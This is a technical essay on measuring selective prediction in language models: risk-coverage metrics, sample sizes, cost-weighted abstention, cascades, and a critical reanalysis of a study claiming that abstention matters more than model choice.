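In the ten-question example, the small model's wrong answers rank fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth. Its risks are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, and their average is 0.189. The larger model's wrong answers rank fifth, eighth and tenth, so its average risk is 0.128.

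An error counts toward the risk at its own rank and at every later one. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the AURC as a weighted sum of errors, in which an error at rank j adds (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/N)/N. With ten answers, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 and one at rank 10 adds 0.010. The small model's error at rank 4 contributes 0.110 of its total AURC of 0.189.

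Zhou and colleagues also give a logarithmic version of the weights, which yields 0.176 for the same model. The two versions converge as N grows. Albzour and Lam compute the area from a coverage of 1/N instead of zero, which gives slightly higher values. AURC figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same estimator.

Traub and colleagues object that the AURC puts too much weight on confident errors. In one of their comparisons on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the more accurate of two methods also ranked its answers better but had the worse AURC. This was caused by a few confident errors out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, defend the weighting because confident answers remain in the selected set as the threshold rises. Their argument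 is stronger for systems that answer few questions. If every system being compared will answer at least 60% of the questions, more than half of the average comes from coverages that nobody will use.

Several alternatives are meant to separate ranking from accuracy. Excess AURC is the model's AURC minus the lowest AURC possible at its accuracy, which the model would reach by ranking every correct answer above every wrong one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports a normalised AURC, which divides this excess by the difference between the AURC of a random ranking and that of the ideal one. Traub and colleagues propose the average described in the previous section, which counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, and call it the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). For the ten-question example, the measures are as follows.

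| Measure | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.189 | 0.128 |
| Lowest possible AURC | 0.113 | 0.065 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.076 | 0.063 |
| Normalised AURC (lower is better) | 0.264 | 0.270 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.833 | 0.810 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.120 | 0.085 |

The larger model has the better excess AURC but the worse AUROC and normalised AURC. Traub and colleagues point out that excess AURC depends on accuracy, so it does not show which model ranks its answers better. AUGRC also combines accuracy and ranking, but it always improves when one improves and the other stays the same. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence methods on five of the six image datasets that Traub and colleagues used. AUGRC gives little weight to low coverage, where a system answers too few questions to make many errors,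 so it is less informative about systems that rarely answer.

None of these areas distinguishes a harmless error from a dangerous one. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC and excess AURC even when one system's errors are more harmful.

Two risk-coverage curves can also cross, which the areas under them don't show. In the previous section's hypothetical example, the model that is equally confident in every answer has an AURC of 0.05 and the model that ranks its answers perfectly has an AURC of 0.23, but the second model has a lower risk at every coverage below about 42%. Traub and colleagues recommend using areas to develop and benchmark methods, and the risk at a chosen coverage to judge a particular application. When only some coverages are relevant, they suggest restricting the AUGRC to that range.

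### How many questions are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models. Adapted to risk at coverage c, with a separate set of questions for each model, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)) / (c × δ²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two risks and δ is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a 5-point difference when the risks are near 30% takes about 1,650 questions per model at 80% coverage. At 20% coverage, detecting the same difference takes about 2,800 questions even if the risks are around 10%, because each model answers only a fifth of the questions.

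Giving both models the same questions reduces this number, since a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. At full coverage, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results would halve it. At lower coverage, the reduction is usually smaller because the models answer partly different sets of questions.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Miller considers it unnecessary for a simple average but useful for more complicated estimates. Risk at matched coverage is one of these, because the threshold depends on the sample. An evaluator draws as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, and keeps both models' answers, grades and scores for each question drawn. The evaluator then sorts the answers again, finds each model's new threshold and records the difference in risk. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences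 form a confidence interval. *Operadic consistency* (2026) uses 2,000 resamples for a similar purpose. If the threshold comes from held-out questions, the evaluator needs to resample those too.

Resampling should keep related questions together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than their individual paraphrases. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

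To claim that the gap between two models narrows, an evaluator needs an interval for the change in the gap. The evaluator can bootstrap this interval by computing the gap at full coverage and at the lower coverage in each resample and subtracting one from the other. To claim that the gap has closed, the evaluator should show that the whole interval for the gap at the lower coverage lies within a margin chosen before seeing the results, such as two points either way. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small test might miss a large one.

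Testing many models or coverages also produces some differences by chance. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and corrected for the number of tests, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

### What a report should state

- The number of questions, how they group together, and how many invalid outputs and safety refusals each model produced.
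- The exact prompt, including whether it allowed abstention, and for forced answers, how often they differ from the ones the model volunteers.
- The confidence signal for each model, the access it requires and its cost, or the identity of the shared scorer.
- The source of the threshold (test answers or held-out questions) and the coverage that each model actually reached.
- The rule for breaking ties and the share of answers in the largest tie.
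- The grading of partial, hedged and mixed replies, and the judge's rate of agreement with people.
- Each model's full-coverage error, its native operating point if it has one, and its risk at several coverages or the whole curve.
- The estimator and scale of any area, together with the AUROC.
- A paired confidence interval for the difference in risk at each coverage, and the number of comparisons made.

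## Should coverage be held fixed at all?

Comparing systems at equal coverage is the right way to explain why one makes fewer errors than another, because it removes the effect of answering fewer questions. It is less useful for choosing a system, because each candidate may work best at a different coverage, and the choice also depends on how harmful a wrong answer is and who handles the questions the system declines.

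### The case for equal coverage

Zhang and colleagues note that models trained to abstain tend to settle into a narrow, cautious range of coverage, even when researchers change the incentives. Such a model may look reliable only because it attempts few hard questions, and comparing models at equal coverage removes that advantage.

Only a comparison at equal coverage also shows how much reliability a larger model adds for its extra cost, because an operator can set an abstention threshold for either model. Tightening a threshold means changing one number and losing some answers, while a larger model costs more on every question. Zellinger and Thomson (2024), in *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, assumed prices of $0.30 per million tokens for Llama3 8B and $5.00 for Llama3 405B, a factor of almost 17.

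The last argument for fixing coverage is that it would make studies easier to compare. According to Zhang and colleagues, papers on abstention training typically report a single score, but not all report the same one. A reader cannot convert one score into another without knowing the coverage. If every study gave the risk at 80% and 60% coverage, readers could compare methods without first agreeing on what an abstention is worth. The studies would still need the same questions and grading, because a model can cover 80% of an easy test without attempting anything difficult.

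### Objections and replies

People who use a closed chatbot cannot change its threshold, so its native coverage is part of the product. Models have something like a threshold even when nobody sets one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 38.6%, so it kept answering at fairly low confidence. A comparison at a much lower coverage would describe behavior that its ordinary users never see. The objection to fixing coverage is therefore correct for someone choosing between finished products, who needs to know how each performs at its native coverage.

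The objection is weaker for developers who build on a model, because they can withhold answers themselves. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, with penalties of at least ten points per error. Withholding answers whose stated confidence fell below a threshold raised all ten models' scores. On a scale where declining every question scores 0, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from −0.80 to −0.12.

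Another objection is that models with equal coverage may answer different questions, so each may be graded on the subset that is easy for it. Suppose half of a test is about medicine and half about history, and two models both have 2% risk at 50% coverage. If one answers only the medical questions and the other only the history questions, they have the same measured reliability, but only the first is useful to a hospital.

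For models from one family, the overlap is probably large. Zellinger and Thomson found that the confidence of Llama3 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, also predicted whether Llama3 70B and 405B would be right. The larger models were less affected by difficulty, but the same questions tended to be hard for them. For unrelated models, an evaluator can report coverage and risk by topic. Grading only the questions that both models answer would not measure how well each model chooses which questions to answer.

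A common coverage can also suit neither model. At 60% coverage, a model that gets 95 of 100 questions right has to withhold at least 35 correct answers. At 80% coverage, a model that gets only 40 right has to give at least 40 wrong answers. This is harmless in a measurement, since the evaluator only simulates withholding answers and can repeat the calculation at any other coverage, but it does harm when someone picks a system because it did better at a coverage that no sensible operator would use.

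Finally, an average over all questions can hide groups of people for whom abstention makes errors more frequent. Jones and colleagues found such groups and give a medical example. A model that detects fluid around the lung in chest X-rays can learn to rely on the tubes doctors use to treat it. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who matter most because some of them are still undiagnosed. On these X-rays, a stricter threshold sometimes raised and sometimes lowered accuracy for the least accurate group. Two models could therefore have the same coverage and risk while one was much more dangerous for untreated patients.

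Every average, including plain accuracy, has this weakness, so abandoning equal coverage would not remove it. Reporting the coverage and risk of each group would reveal the problem, and training can reduce it. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for all groups at full coverage, abstention improved accuracy in every group. Their method requires group labels for the training examples, which are not always available.

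### Limiting the risk or pricing the errors

An operator with a safety requirement can fix the risk instead of the coverage. The operator sets a limit, such as 5%, and chooses the model that answers the most questions without exceeding it. This works well when a contract or regulator specifies an acceptable error rate, but a low risk is hard to measure. At 40% coverage on a test of 1,000 questions, a risk of 5% means only 20 errors, so a few more or fewer could decide whether a model passes.

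The other option is to put a price on errors. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns nothing, a system with coverage c and risk r earns on average

payoff = c × (1 − (1 + L) × r)

per question. The evaluator can then compare the models with each at the coverage where its own payoff is highest. The confidence target t that Kalai and colleagues propose to state in the test instructions is the same scheme with L = t/(1 − t).

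Kalai and colleagues accept that a penalty based on real harm would be impractical, because it would differ between problems, applications and groups of users. They argue that a stated threshold makes grading objective even if its value is somewhat arbitrary. Several human exams have worked this way, including India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT. They also want to add thresholds to established tests, such as SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software. A separate test that rewards caution would have little influence if the best-known tests kept rewarding guessing.

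However, results under a penalty stated in the prompt depend on more than reliability, because the model also has to act on the penalty. Wang and colleagues found that abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that the prompt's wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

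A model can therefore earn a low payoff because it ignores the threshold, even if it knows a lot and ranks its answers well. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train a single model to follow any target in its prompt, which earlier researchers had tried without success. An evaluator who does not want to test this skill can collect the answers without mentioning a penalty and apply the threshold afterwards, but this brings back the problem of how to set it. Moon adjusted the models' confidence scores on TriviaQA, then applied thresholds to them on PopQA, another set of factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, this did worse than adding the line to the prompt.

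For a single model, the choice between these criteria changes only where the threshold goes. Franc and colleagues compared three ways of stating the problem:

- minimise the total cost when each error and each rejection has a price
- answer as many questions as possible within a limit on risk
- minimise the risk while answering at least a given share of the questions

They proved that the same kind of rule is optimal for all three. Under such a rule, the system withholds every answer whose chance of error is above a cut-off.

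With a penalty L, the system should decline any answer whose chance of error exceeds 1/(1 + L), which is 5% when L is 19. A 5% risk limit applies only to the average, so the system can give some answers with, for example, a 12% chance of error if enough others are very safe. An operator who would never knowingly give an answer with a 12% chance of error should therefore use a penalty rather than a risk limit.

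### When the risk-coverage curves cross

Franc and colleagues' result concerns the best rule for one problem, so it does not imply that the criteria rank two different models in the same order. Suppose an operator can run each of two models at either 80% or 40% coverage. Model A's risk is 10% at 80% coverage and 8% at 40%, while Model B's is 15% and 3%. The results for every 100 questions are as follows:

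| Model and coverage | Correct | Wrong | Payoff if L = 1 | Payoff if L = 4 | Payoff if L = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 80% | 72.0 | 8.0 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 24.0 |
| A at 40% | 36.8 | 3.2 | 33.6 | 24.0 | 17.6 |
| B at 80% | 68.0 | 12.0 | 56.0 | 20.0 | −4.0 |
| B at 40% | 38.8 | 1.2 | 37.6 | 34.0 | 31.6 |

At equal coverage, A is more reliable at 80% and B is more reliable at 40%. If the risk limit is 5%, only B can meet it. If the limit is 10%, both can, but A is better because it answers 80 questions within the limit and B answers only 40.

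With a penalty of L per error, A scores 72 − 8L at 80% coverage and B scores 38.8 − 1.2L at 40%. The scores are equal when 6.8L = 33.2, so L is about 4.9. A is the better choice when the penalty is below that, and B when it is above. This penalty corresponds to a confidence target of about 0.83.

Raising A's coverage from 40% to 80% adds 35.2 correct answers and 4.8 wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile as long as L, the number of points lost per wrong answer, is below about 7.3. For B, the same step adds 29.2 correct answers and 10.8 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if L is below 2.7. When L is between 2.7 and 7.3, A should therefore answer 80% of the questions and B only 40%, so a comparison at equal coverage would run at least one of them at the wrong setting.

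The AURC does not settle the matter either. Franc and colleagues show that it is the expected risk when the target coverage is picked at random, and an operator who knows the cost of an error has no reason to pick it that way.

The criteria do agree when one curve lies below the other everywhere. If A has a lower risk than B at every coverage, A wins any comparison at equal coverage. A also at least ties under any risk limit, because it can match the highest coverage B reaches within the limit, at a lower risk. With a penalty, A scores higher than B even at B's best coverage, and may score higher still at another. An evaluator who finds that the curves do not cross therefore doesn't need to choose between the criteria, provided that the gap between the curves is larger than the sampling error.

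### Estimating the answers that a system withholds

An evaluator can also try to remove abstention from the comparison. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) proposes a counterfactual score, the score a system would get if it could not abstain. For accuracy, this is one minus the full-coverage error. An evaluator who has the withheld answers can calculate it directly. The proposal is for cases where the supplier hides them, such as a free version of a paid service that declines some requests. A buyer may want to know how good the paid version is, or how a system would perform in an emergency when nobody else can answer.

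Choe and colleagues treat the hidden answers as missing data. In an example based on theirs, a system answers all 50 questions of one kind correctly. It answers only 10 of 50 questions of another kind and gets 8 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is 58/60, or 97%. But if those 10 are a random fifth of the second kind, each stands for five questions, and the estimated accuracy on all 100 questions is (50 + 5 × 8)/100, or 90%.

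Real questions do not come in two neat kinds, so the method estimates two quantities for each question x. One is the chance a(x) that the system answers it, and the other is the score m(x) that it would be likely to get. The counterfactual score is then the average over all questions of

m(x) + (R / a(x)) × (S − m(x))

where R is 1 if the system answered and 0 if it abstained, and S is the actual score of an answer. The second term corrects the predicted scores wherever an actual score is available, and it gives more weight to answers on questions that the system usually declines.

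In a simulation, Choe and colleagues compared two classifiers whose accuracy was 86% and 81% on the questions they answered, but whose counterfactual accuracy was 86% and 74%. With flexible methods for estimating the two quantities, the 95% confidence intervals for the difference in counterfactual accuracy missed the true value about 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals based on the predicted scores alone missed it at least 64% of the time.

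The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that, for a given question, whether the system abstains is unrelated to the score its answer would get. For a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input, this holds if the test data are independent of the training data. A language model that samples its answers may violate the assumption, because an unlucky sample can produce both a wrong answer and the low confidence that makes the system abstain.

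The other assumption is that the system has at least a small chance of answering every question. A fixed threshold violates this because the system never answers questions below it, and could perform arbitrarily badly on them without the evaluator noticing. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors could require suppliers to answer every question with some minimum probability. Their method did find the correct result in a test with two fixed thresholds on one image classifier, but they attribute this to the two versions withholding similar images and happening to score similarly on them, which an evaluator could not rely on.

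Even with perfect estimates, the counterfactual score compares only the models and ignores how well each system chooses what to withhold. Condessa and colleagues proposed a measure called classification quality, which also counts a withheld answer as a success if it would have been wrong. Choe and colleagues show that the two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. They add a second system that abstains in the same way but gets only 60% of the second kind of question right, compared with 80% for the first. Its counterfactual score is lower (80% against 90%), but its classification quality is higher (72% against 66%) because more of the answers it withholds would have been wrong. The second system is worse both on the questions it answers and at full coverage, so classification quality is poorly suited to choosing between models, though it can still compare rejection rules for one model.

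### Who takes the declined question

So far, an abstention has had a fixed value. In practice, its value depends on what happens next. If a person or another system takes the declined questions and gets a share h of them wrong, the share of all questions that end with a wrong answer is

total error = c × r + (1 − c) × h

Suppose that model A answers 80% of the questions with a risk of 10% and model B answers 40% with a risk of 3%, as in the example of crossing curves. If an expert answers the remaining questions and is wrong on 5% of them, A leads to 9 wrong answers per 100 questions and B to 4.2. If users instead turn to a poor source that is wrong 30% of the time, A leads to 14 and B to 19.2, so the more cautious system leads to more errors overall. The order changes when h, the error rate of the expert or other source, is 17%.

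The operator also has to decide whether avoiding more errors is worth the expert's time. If the expert is wrong 5% of the time, B avoids 4.8 errors but sends the expert 40 more questions, or about eight for each error avoided. It is also important to measure h on the declined questions themselves, since they are usually harder than average. Choe and colleagues mention a hospital that passes declined scans to a radiologist, who may be unsure about the same ones.

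### Cascades from small to large models

When a larger model takes the questions that a small one declines, the two form a cascade. When the small model abstains, the user gets a slower and more expensive answer. If the large model has to answer every question it receives, the cascade has full coverage, so an evaluator can compare it with the large model alone on accuracy and cost.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a cascade, COREA, from the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 (*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*). They trained the small model to state its confidence in each answer, and the large model takes over when that confidence is too low. The table gives the results on mathematics problems like those used in training, on other mathematics tests, and on tests of science and common sense.

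| Test | Small model alone | Large model alone | COREA | Passed to the large model | Cost compared with the large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics like the training problems | 56.6% | 69.0% | 67.5% | 59.9% | −6.7% |
| Other mathematics | 72.1% | 79.6% | 77.9% | 35.5% | −21.5% |
| Science and common sense | 64.7% | 71.4% | 69.7% | 59.0% | −16.8% |

The cascade comes within two points of the large model on every test. We can estimate how much of this comes from choosing the right questions to pass on by comparing it with passing on the same share at random. On the other mathematics tests, random choice would give roughly 72.1 + 0.355 × 7.5, or 74.8%, so COREA's choice adds about three points. On science and common sense, random choice would give about 68.7% and COREA adds only one point, so the small model's confidence was much less useful there.

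The savings are also smaller than the share of questions that the small model answers itself. On the other mathematics tests, it answers almost two thirds, but the cost falls by only about a fifth. Part of the reason is that the small model runs on every question, including those it passes to the large model. Judging by these figures, the questions it passes on also cost about 50% more than the large model's average question, because hard problems need longer answers.

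The same study shows how a shared threshold can distort a comparison. It tested several confidence signals and used the large model's accuracy as the threshold for all of them. On science and common sense, the share of questions passed on ranged from 1% to 79%, so the accuracies of those cascades are not directly comparable. Plotting accuracy against cost at many thresholds, as the study also does for one test, avoids this problem.

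A cascade can also decline to answer, which brings coverage back as a third quantity. Zellinger and Thomson linked Llama3 8B, 70B and 405B. The first two models could answer a question, pass it on or decline it for the whole system, and the last could only answer or decline. On MMLU, the cascade matched Llama3 405B's error rates at the same abstention rates for less than $3 per million tokens, compared with $5 for 405B alone. At about the same cost as 405B, it made fewer errors at every abstention rate. Some of this advantage may come from the search for thresholds, because they searched more than 50 million combinations for the cascade, while a single model has only one threshold to set.

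Sending hard questions to the large model helps only if it handles them better than the small model does. Zellinger and Thomson express the reduction in error, compared with sending the same number at random, as the difference between two covariances. One measures how much more often the small model errs on the questions it sends, and the other measures how much more often the large model errs on those same questions. If difficulty affected both models equally, choosing the hard questions would be no better than choosing at random.

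Because small and large models have difficulty with similar questions, a small model can also predict when a large one would decline. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) compares cascades in which any model can decline with cascades in which only the last one can. In its example, a large model declines 30% of the questions. If the small models flag a fifth of these in advance, and 80% of the questions they flag are ones the large model would decline, the cost falls by 6.75% while the abstention rate rises only to 31.5%.

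The two kinds of cascade abstain at different rates, so Zellinger and colleagues compared them with a single loss:

loss = share of wrong answers + λ₁ × average cost + λ₂ × abstention rate

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much cost and missing answers count relative to errors. The researchers chose the best thresholds for each pair of weights and averaged the loss over many pairs. Across six tests, early abstention lowered the loss by 2.2% on average. It reduced cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, and increased abstention by 4.1%. Some of the reduction in errors therefore came from answering less, but the loss already includes a penalty for each abstention. The benefit was greatest for users who cared about cost and did not mind missing answers. On one of the six tests, early abstention raised the loss by about 2%.

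## What does the study that put abstention ahead of model choice show?

The error rates that Abdaljalil and colleagues report for each model at full, 90% and 80% coverage do not support their claim that the gap between models narrows once coverage is equal. On one test, the models' error rates differ about as much at 80% coverage as at full coverage, and on the other they hardly differ even at full coverage. The design also limits what the study could have found, because the language models being compared determine neither the verdicts nor the confidence scores.

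### How the system reaches a verdict

The study, from February 2026, covers six models: FLAN-T5-large (under a billion parameters), Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, a DeepSeek chat model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. It uses two tests that come with evidence. In SciFact, the system reads sentences from research abstracts and decides whether they support a claim, refute it or don't contain enough information. In PubMedQA, it reads the abstract of a biomedical paper and answers a question with yes, no or maybe.

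The system works in five steps:

1. The language model splits the claim or question into separate conditions, usually two to four, and marks about two thirds of them as critical.
2. An entailment model, a program that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, compares each condition with the evidence. It is a version of DeBERTa, and it stays the same throughout the study. Each condition gets a support score and a contradiction score between 0 and 1.
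3. From these scores, the system labels the condition as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence.
4. Fixed rules turn the labels into a verdict. A single contradicted critical condition leads to "refuted" or "no". Otherwise, a SciFact claim needs support for all its critical conditions to count as supported, while a PubMedQA question needs support for only one to get a "yes". In all remaining cases, the verdict is "not enough information" or "maybe".
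5. The system computes a confidence score and withholds the verdict if the score is below a threshold.

"Not enough information" is therefore an answer, which can be right or wrong, and not an abstention. The confidence score is

confidence = largest value of |support − contradiction| among the critical conditions

Suppose a claim has two critical conditions. The first scores 0.97 for support and 0.02 for contradiction, a margin of 0.95. The second scores 0.20 and 0.80, a margin of −0.60. The second condition makes the verdict "refuted", but the system takes its confidence of 0.95 from the first, which supports the claim. Abdaljalil and colleagues considered using the smallest or the average margin instead, but chose the largest because it responds to any single strong piece of evidence.

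### The claim and the reasons for it

The study gives four reasons for putting abstention first and for saying that differences between models "narrow substantially" at equal coverage. The models have similar accuracy when they must answer every question, and their risk-coverage curves have similar shapes. In several cases, a smaller model at reduced coverage has a lower risk than a larger model that must answer everything. The error rate is highest in a version of the system that cannot abstain.

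### Does the gap narrow?

The table shows the published results for PubMedQA. The last column is the rejection precision at 80% coverage, calculated from the other figures with the formula for r(c).

| Model | Full-coverage error | Risk at 90% coverage | Risk at 80% coverage | Withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 34% |
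| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 52% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 63% |

The difference between the best and the worst model is 21.0 points at full coverage, 22.4 at 90% and 20.0 at 80%. All six models have a higher error rate at 80% coverage than at full coverage, because the withheld answers were right more often than the ones given. The paper proves that a stricter threshold can't raise the error rate, but the proof assumes that less confident answers are wrong at least as often as more confident ones. That assumption fails on PubMedQA at these coverages.

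The gap between FLAN-T5-large and GPT-5.2 shrinks from 21.0 to 19.3 points at 80% coverage, but only because abstention made FLAN-T5-large worse by 2.3 points and GPT-5.2 worse by 0.6. Among the five models other than FLAN-T5-large, the spread falls from 13.5 to 10.3 points.

Changes this small may be due to chance. Every accuracy in the paper is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests that each test had 200 questions. If so, a risk near 60% at 80% coverage has a standard error of about 4 points. The figures therefore don't prove that abstention does harm on PubMedQA, especially because all six runs share the same questions and entailment model. But they don't show it helping at these coverages either, while switching from GPT-5.2 to FLAN-T5-large lowers the error rate by about 20 points. On PubMedQA, the choice of model therefore matters more than abstention, which is the opposite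 of the paper's conclusion.

On SciFact, the six error rates lie between 59.5% and 60.5% at full coverage and between 49.6% and 50.6% at 80% coverage. The one-point spread at full coverage amounts to two claims out of 200, so there was no real gap for abstention to narrow. Abstention lowered the error rate by about 10 points, which makes SciFact the only test in the table where it reduced errors more than model choice did.

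The SciFact results also show that comparing two models is misleading when only one may abstain. FLAN-T5-large has a risk of 49.6% at 80% coverage, compared with 60.5% for GPT-5.2 at full coverage, so the smaller model seems 11 points better. When GPT-5.2 also answers only 80% of the claims, its risk falls to 50.6% and the smaller model's advantage shrinks to one point.

### What the language models contribute

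The curves are similar partly because of the study's design. The entailment model supplies both the labels that the rules turn into a verdict and the scores used to calculate confidence, so a language model can affect the result mainly through the conditions it writes. The study keeps the entailment model fixed so that it cannot cause differences in the results, but this also prevents most of a larger model's knowledge from affecting the verdict.

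They also tested three altered versions of the system with GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large. The results for GPT-5.2 are as follows.

| Version | PubMedQA accuracy | PubMedQA risk at 80% | PubMedQA AURC | SciFact accuracy | SciFact risk at 80% | SciFact AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 35.0% | 65.6% | 0.464 | 39.5% | 50.6% | 0.226 |
| No splitting into conditions | 55.0% | 47.2% | 0.444 | 39.5% | 50.2% | 0.227 |
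| No entailment model | 17.5% | 66.0% | 0.413 | 100% | 0% | 0.000 |
| No abstention | 34.0% | 71.7% | 0.471 | 0% | 100% | 0.843 |

When the system doesn't split the question into conditions, it passes the whole question to the entailment model and doesn't use the language model. GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large therefore get identical results, and their accuracy on PubMedQA rises from 35.0% and 37.5% to 55.0%. FLAN-T5-large is the only model with which the system does as well using conditions (56.0%) as it does without them. According to the paper, FLAN-T5-large also writes fewer speculative conditions than the other models. The ranking on PubMedQA may therefore mostly reflect how much each model's conditions hinder the entailment model.

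Abdaljalil and colleagues offer a different explanation for the lower risk without splitting. They suggest that the system abstains earlier, which lowers the risk artificially. But earlier abstention can't explain a lower risk at a fixed coverage of 80%, or a higher accuracy at full coverage, where the system answers every question.

Accuracy on PubMedQA is also low in absolute terms. According to *From Beginner to Expert* (2023), the correct answer is "yes" for 55.2% of the 1,000 questions that experts labelled, "no" for 33.8% and "maybe" for 11.0%. If the study's sample had the same mix, a program that always answered "yes" would be more accurate than five of the six models.

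Language models can do much better on SciFact when they judge the evidence themselves. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Kumar (2026) gave models each claim with the evidence sentences that SciFact's annotators had marked. GPT-4o reached 85.8% accuracy and GPT-5 reached 76.9%. The two studies used different samples and models, but the difficulty of the claims alone cannot explain such a large difference from 40%.

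### Signs that the SciFact sample had only one correct label

The accuracy of 100% without the entailment model points to a more basic problem. The published figures imply that every SciFact claim in the sample had the same correct label, although the paper does not report this.

The paper reports both accuracy and macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 score combines the share of the system's uses of that label that were correct with the share of the claims with that label that the system found. When accuracy is 100%, every label that occurs in the sample has an F1 of 1, and a label that never occurs counts as 0. The version without the entailment model had an accuracy of 100% and a macro-F1 of 0.333, which is possible only if just one of the three labels occurs in the sample.

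The main results fit the same explanation. Suppose only one label is ever correct and the system chooses it for a share a of the claims. All its uses of that label are correct, and it finds a share a of the claims that have it, so

macro-F1 = 2a / (3(1 + a))

For accuracies of 39.5%, 40% and 40.5%, this gives 0.189, 0.190 and 0.192. The published scores of all six models agree to within 0.001.

The altered versions also show that the correct label must be "not enough information" in every case. Without the entailment model, the system has no evidence scores, so it falls back on that label and is always right. When abstention is removed instead, the system has to give a definite verdict and is always wrong. The paper calls the perfect accuracy degenerate and attributes it to a default that mirrors "the majority or null label". But always giving the majority label produces 100% accuracy only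 if there are no other labels.

A normal SciFact sample contains all three labels. *Stop or Clarify?* (2026) counts 124 supported claims, 64 refuted claims and 112 without enough information in the development set, and *Multi-Evidence based Fact Verification via A Confidential Graph Neural Network* (2024) reports 100 of each in the test set. If the study used 200 claims from either set, they can't all have the same label, because no label has more than 124 claims in either set.

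A mistake in reading the labels would explain the figures better than an odd selection of claims would. Kumar found that all of SciFact's "not enough information" claims have empty evidence fields. If the study had used only these claims, with the evidence supplied by the dataset, the entailment model would have had no text to assess, and the system should have returned "not enough information" every time. But it gave a definite verdict on about 60% of the claims, so it must have had some text. Some of these verdicts may have been right even though the study counted them as wrong.

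Because the only correct SciFact label is "not enough information", the curves show only whether that verdict gets higher confidence than the other two, not how well the system recognises its errors. That verdict apparently does get higher confidence, almost without exception. At an accuracy of 39.5%, the lowest possible risk at 80% coverage is 1 − 0.395/0.8, or 50.6%, which is exactly the figure for GPT-5.2.

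This is hard to reconcile with the published confidence formula. A condition with no evidence either way has a margin near zero, so the system should withhold "not enough information" verdicts first, and the risk should rise. A claim split into several conditions can be an exception if one condition has strong support and another has no evidence. But the risk was just as low when each claim was kept as a single condition. The program may have calculated confidence differently on SciFact.

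The single label also undermines the study's argument from the version without abstention, whose high error rate is cited as confirmation that abstention is the main way the system controls error. Removing a threshold cannot change accuracy at full coverage, where no answer is withheld. Accuracy fell from about 40% to zero because this version also lost the option of answering "not enough information", the only correct answer in the sample. On PubMedQA, where other answers can be correct, the same change lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 35.0% to 34.0% and raised Mistral Large's from 37.5% to 39.5%.

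### An area that comes out too small

One set of figures in the main table does seem to support a narrowing gap between the models. On PubMedQA, the AURC ranges only from 0.389 for FLAN-T5-large to 0.464 for GPT-5.2, a difference of 0.075, while the full-coverage errors differ by 0.21. Since the AURC averages error over all coverages, this suggests that the models' error rates are closer together somewhere below 80% coverage.

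However, results for the altered versions of the system show that the reported AURC values are too small. A system that is always wrong has a risk of 1 at every coverage, so its AURC must be 1. For the version without abstention on SciFact, the paper reports an AURC of 0.843 with GPT-5.2 and 0.833 with Mistral Large. This may be because the calculation starts at the lowest coverage a threshold can reach and leaves out everything below it.

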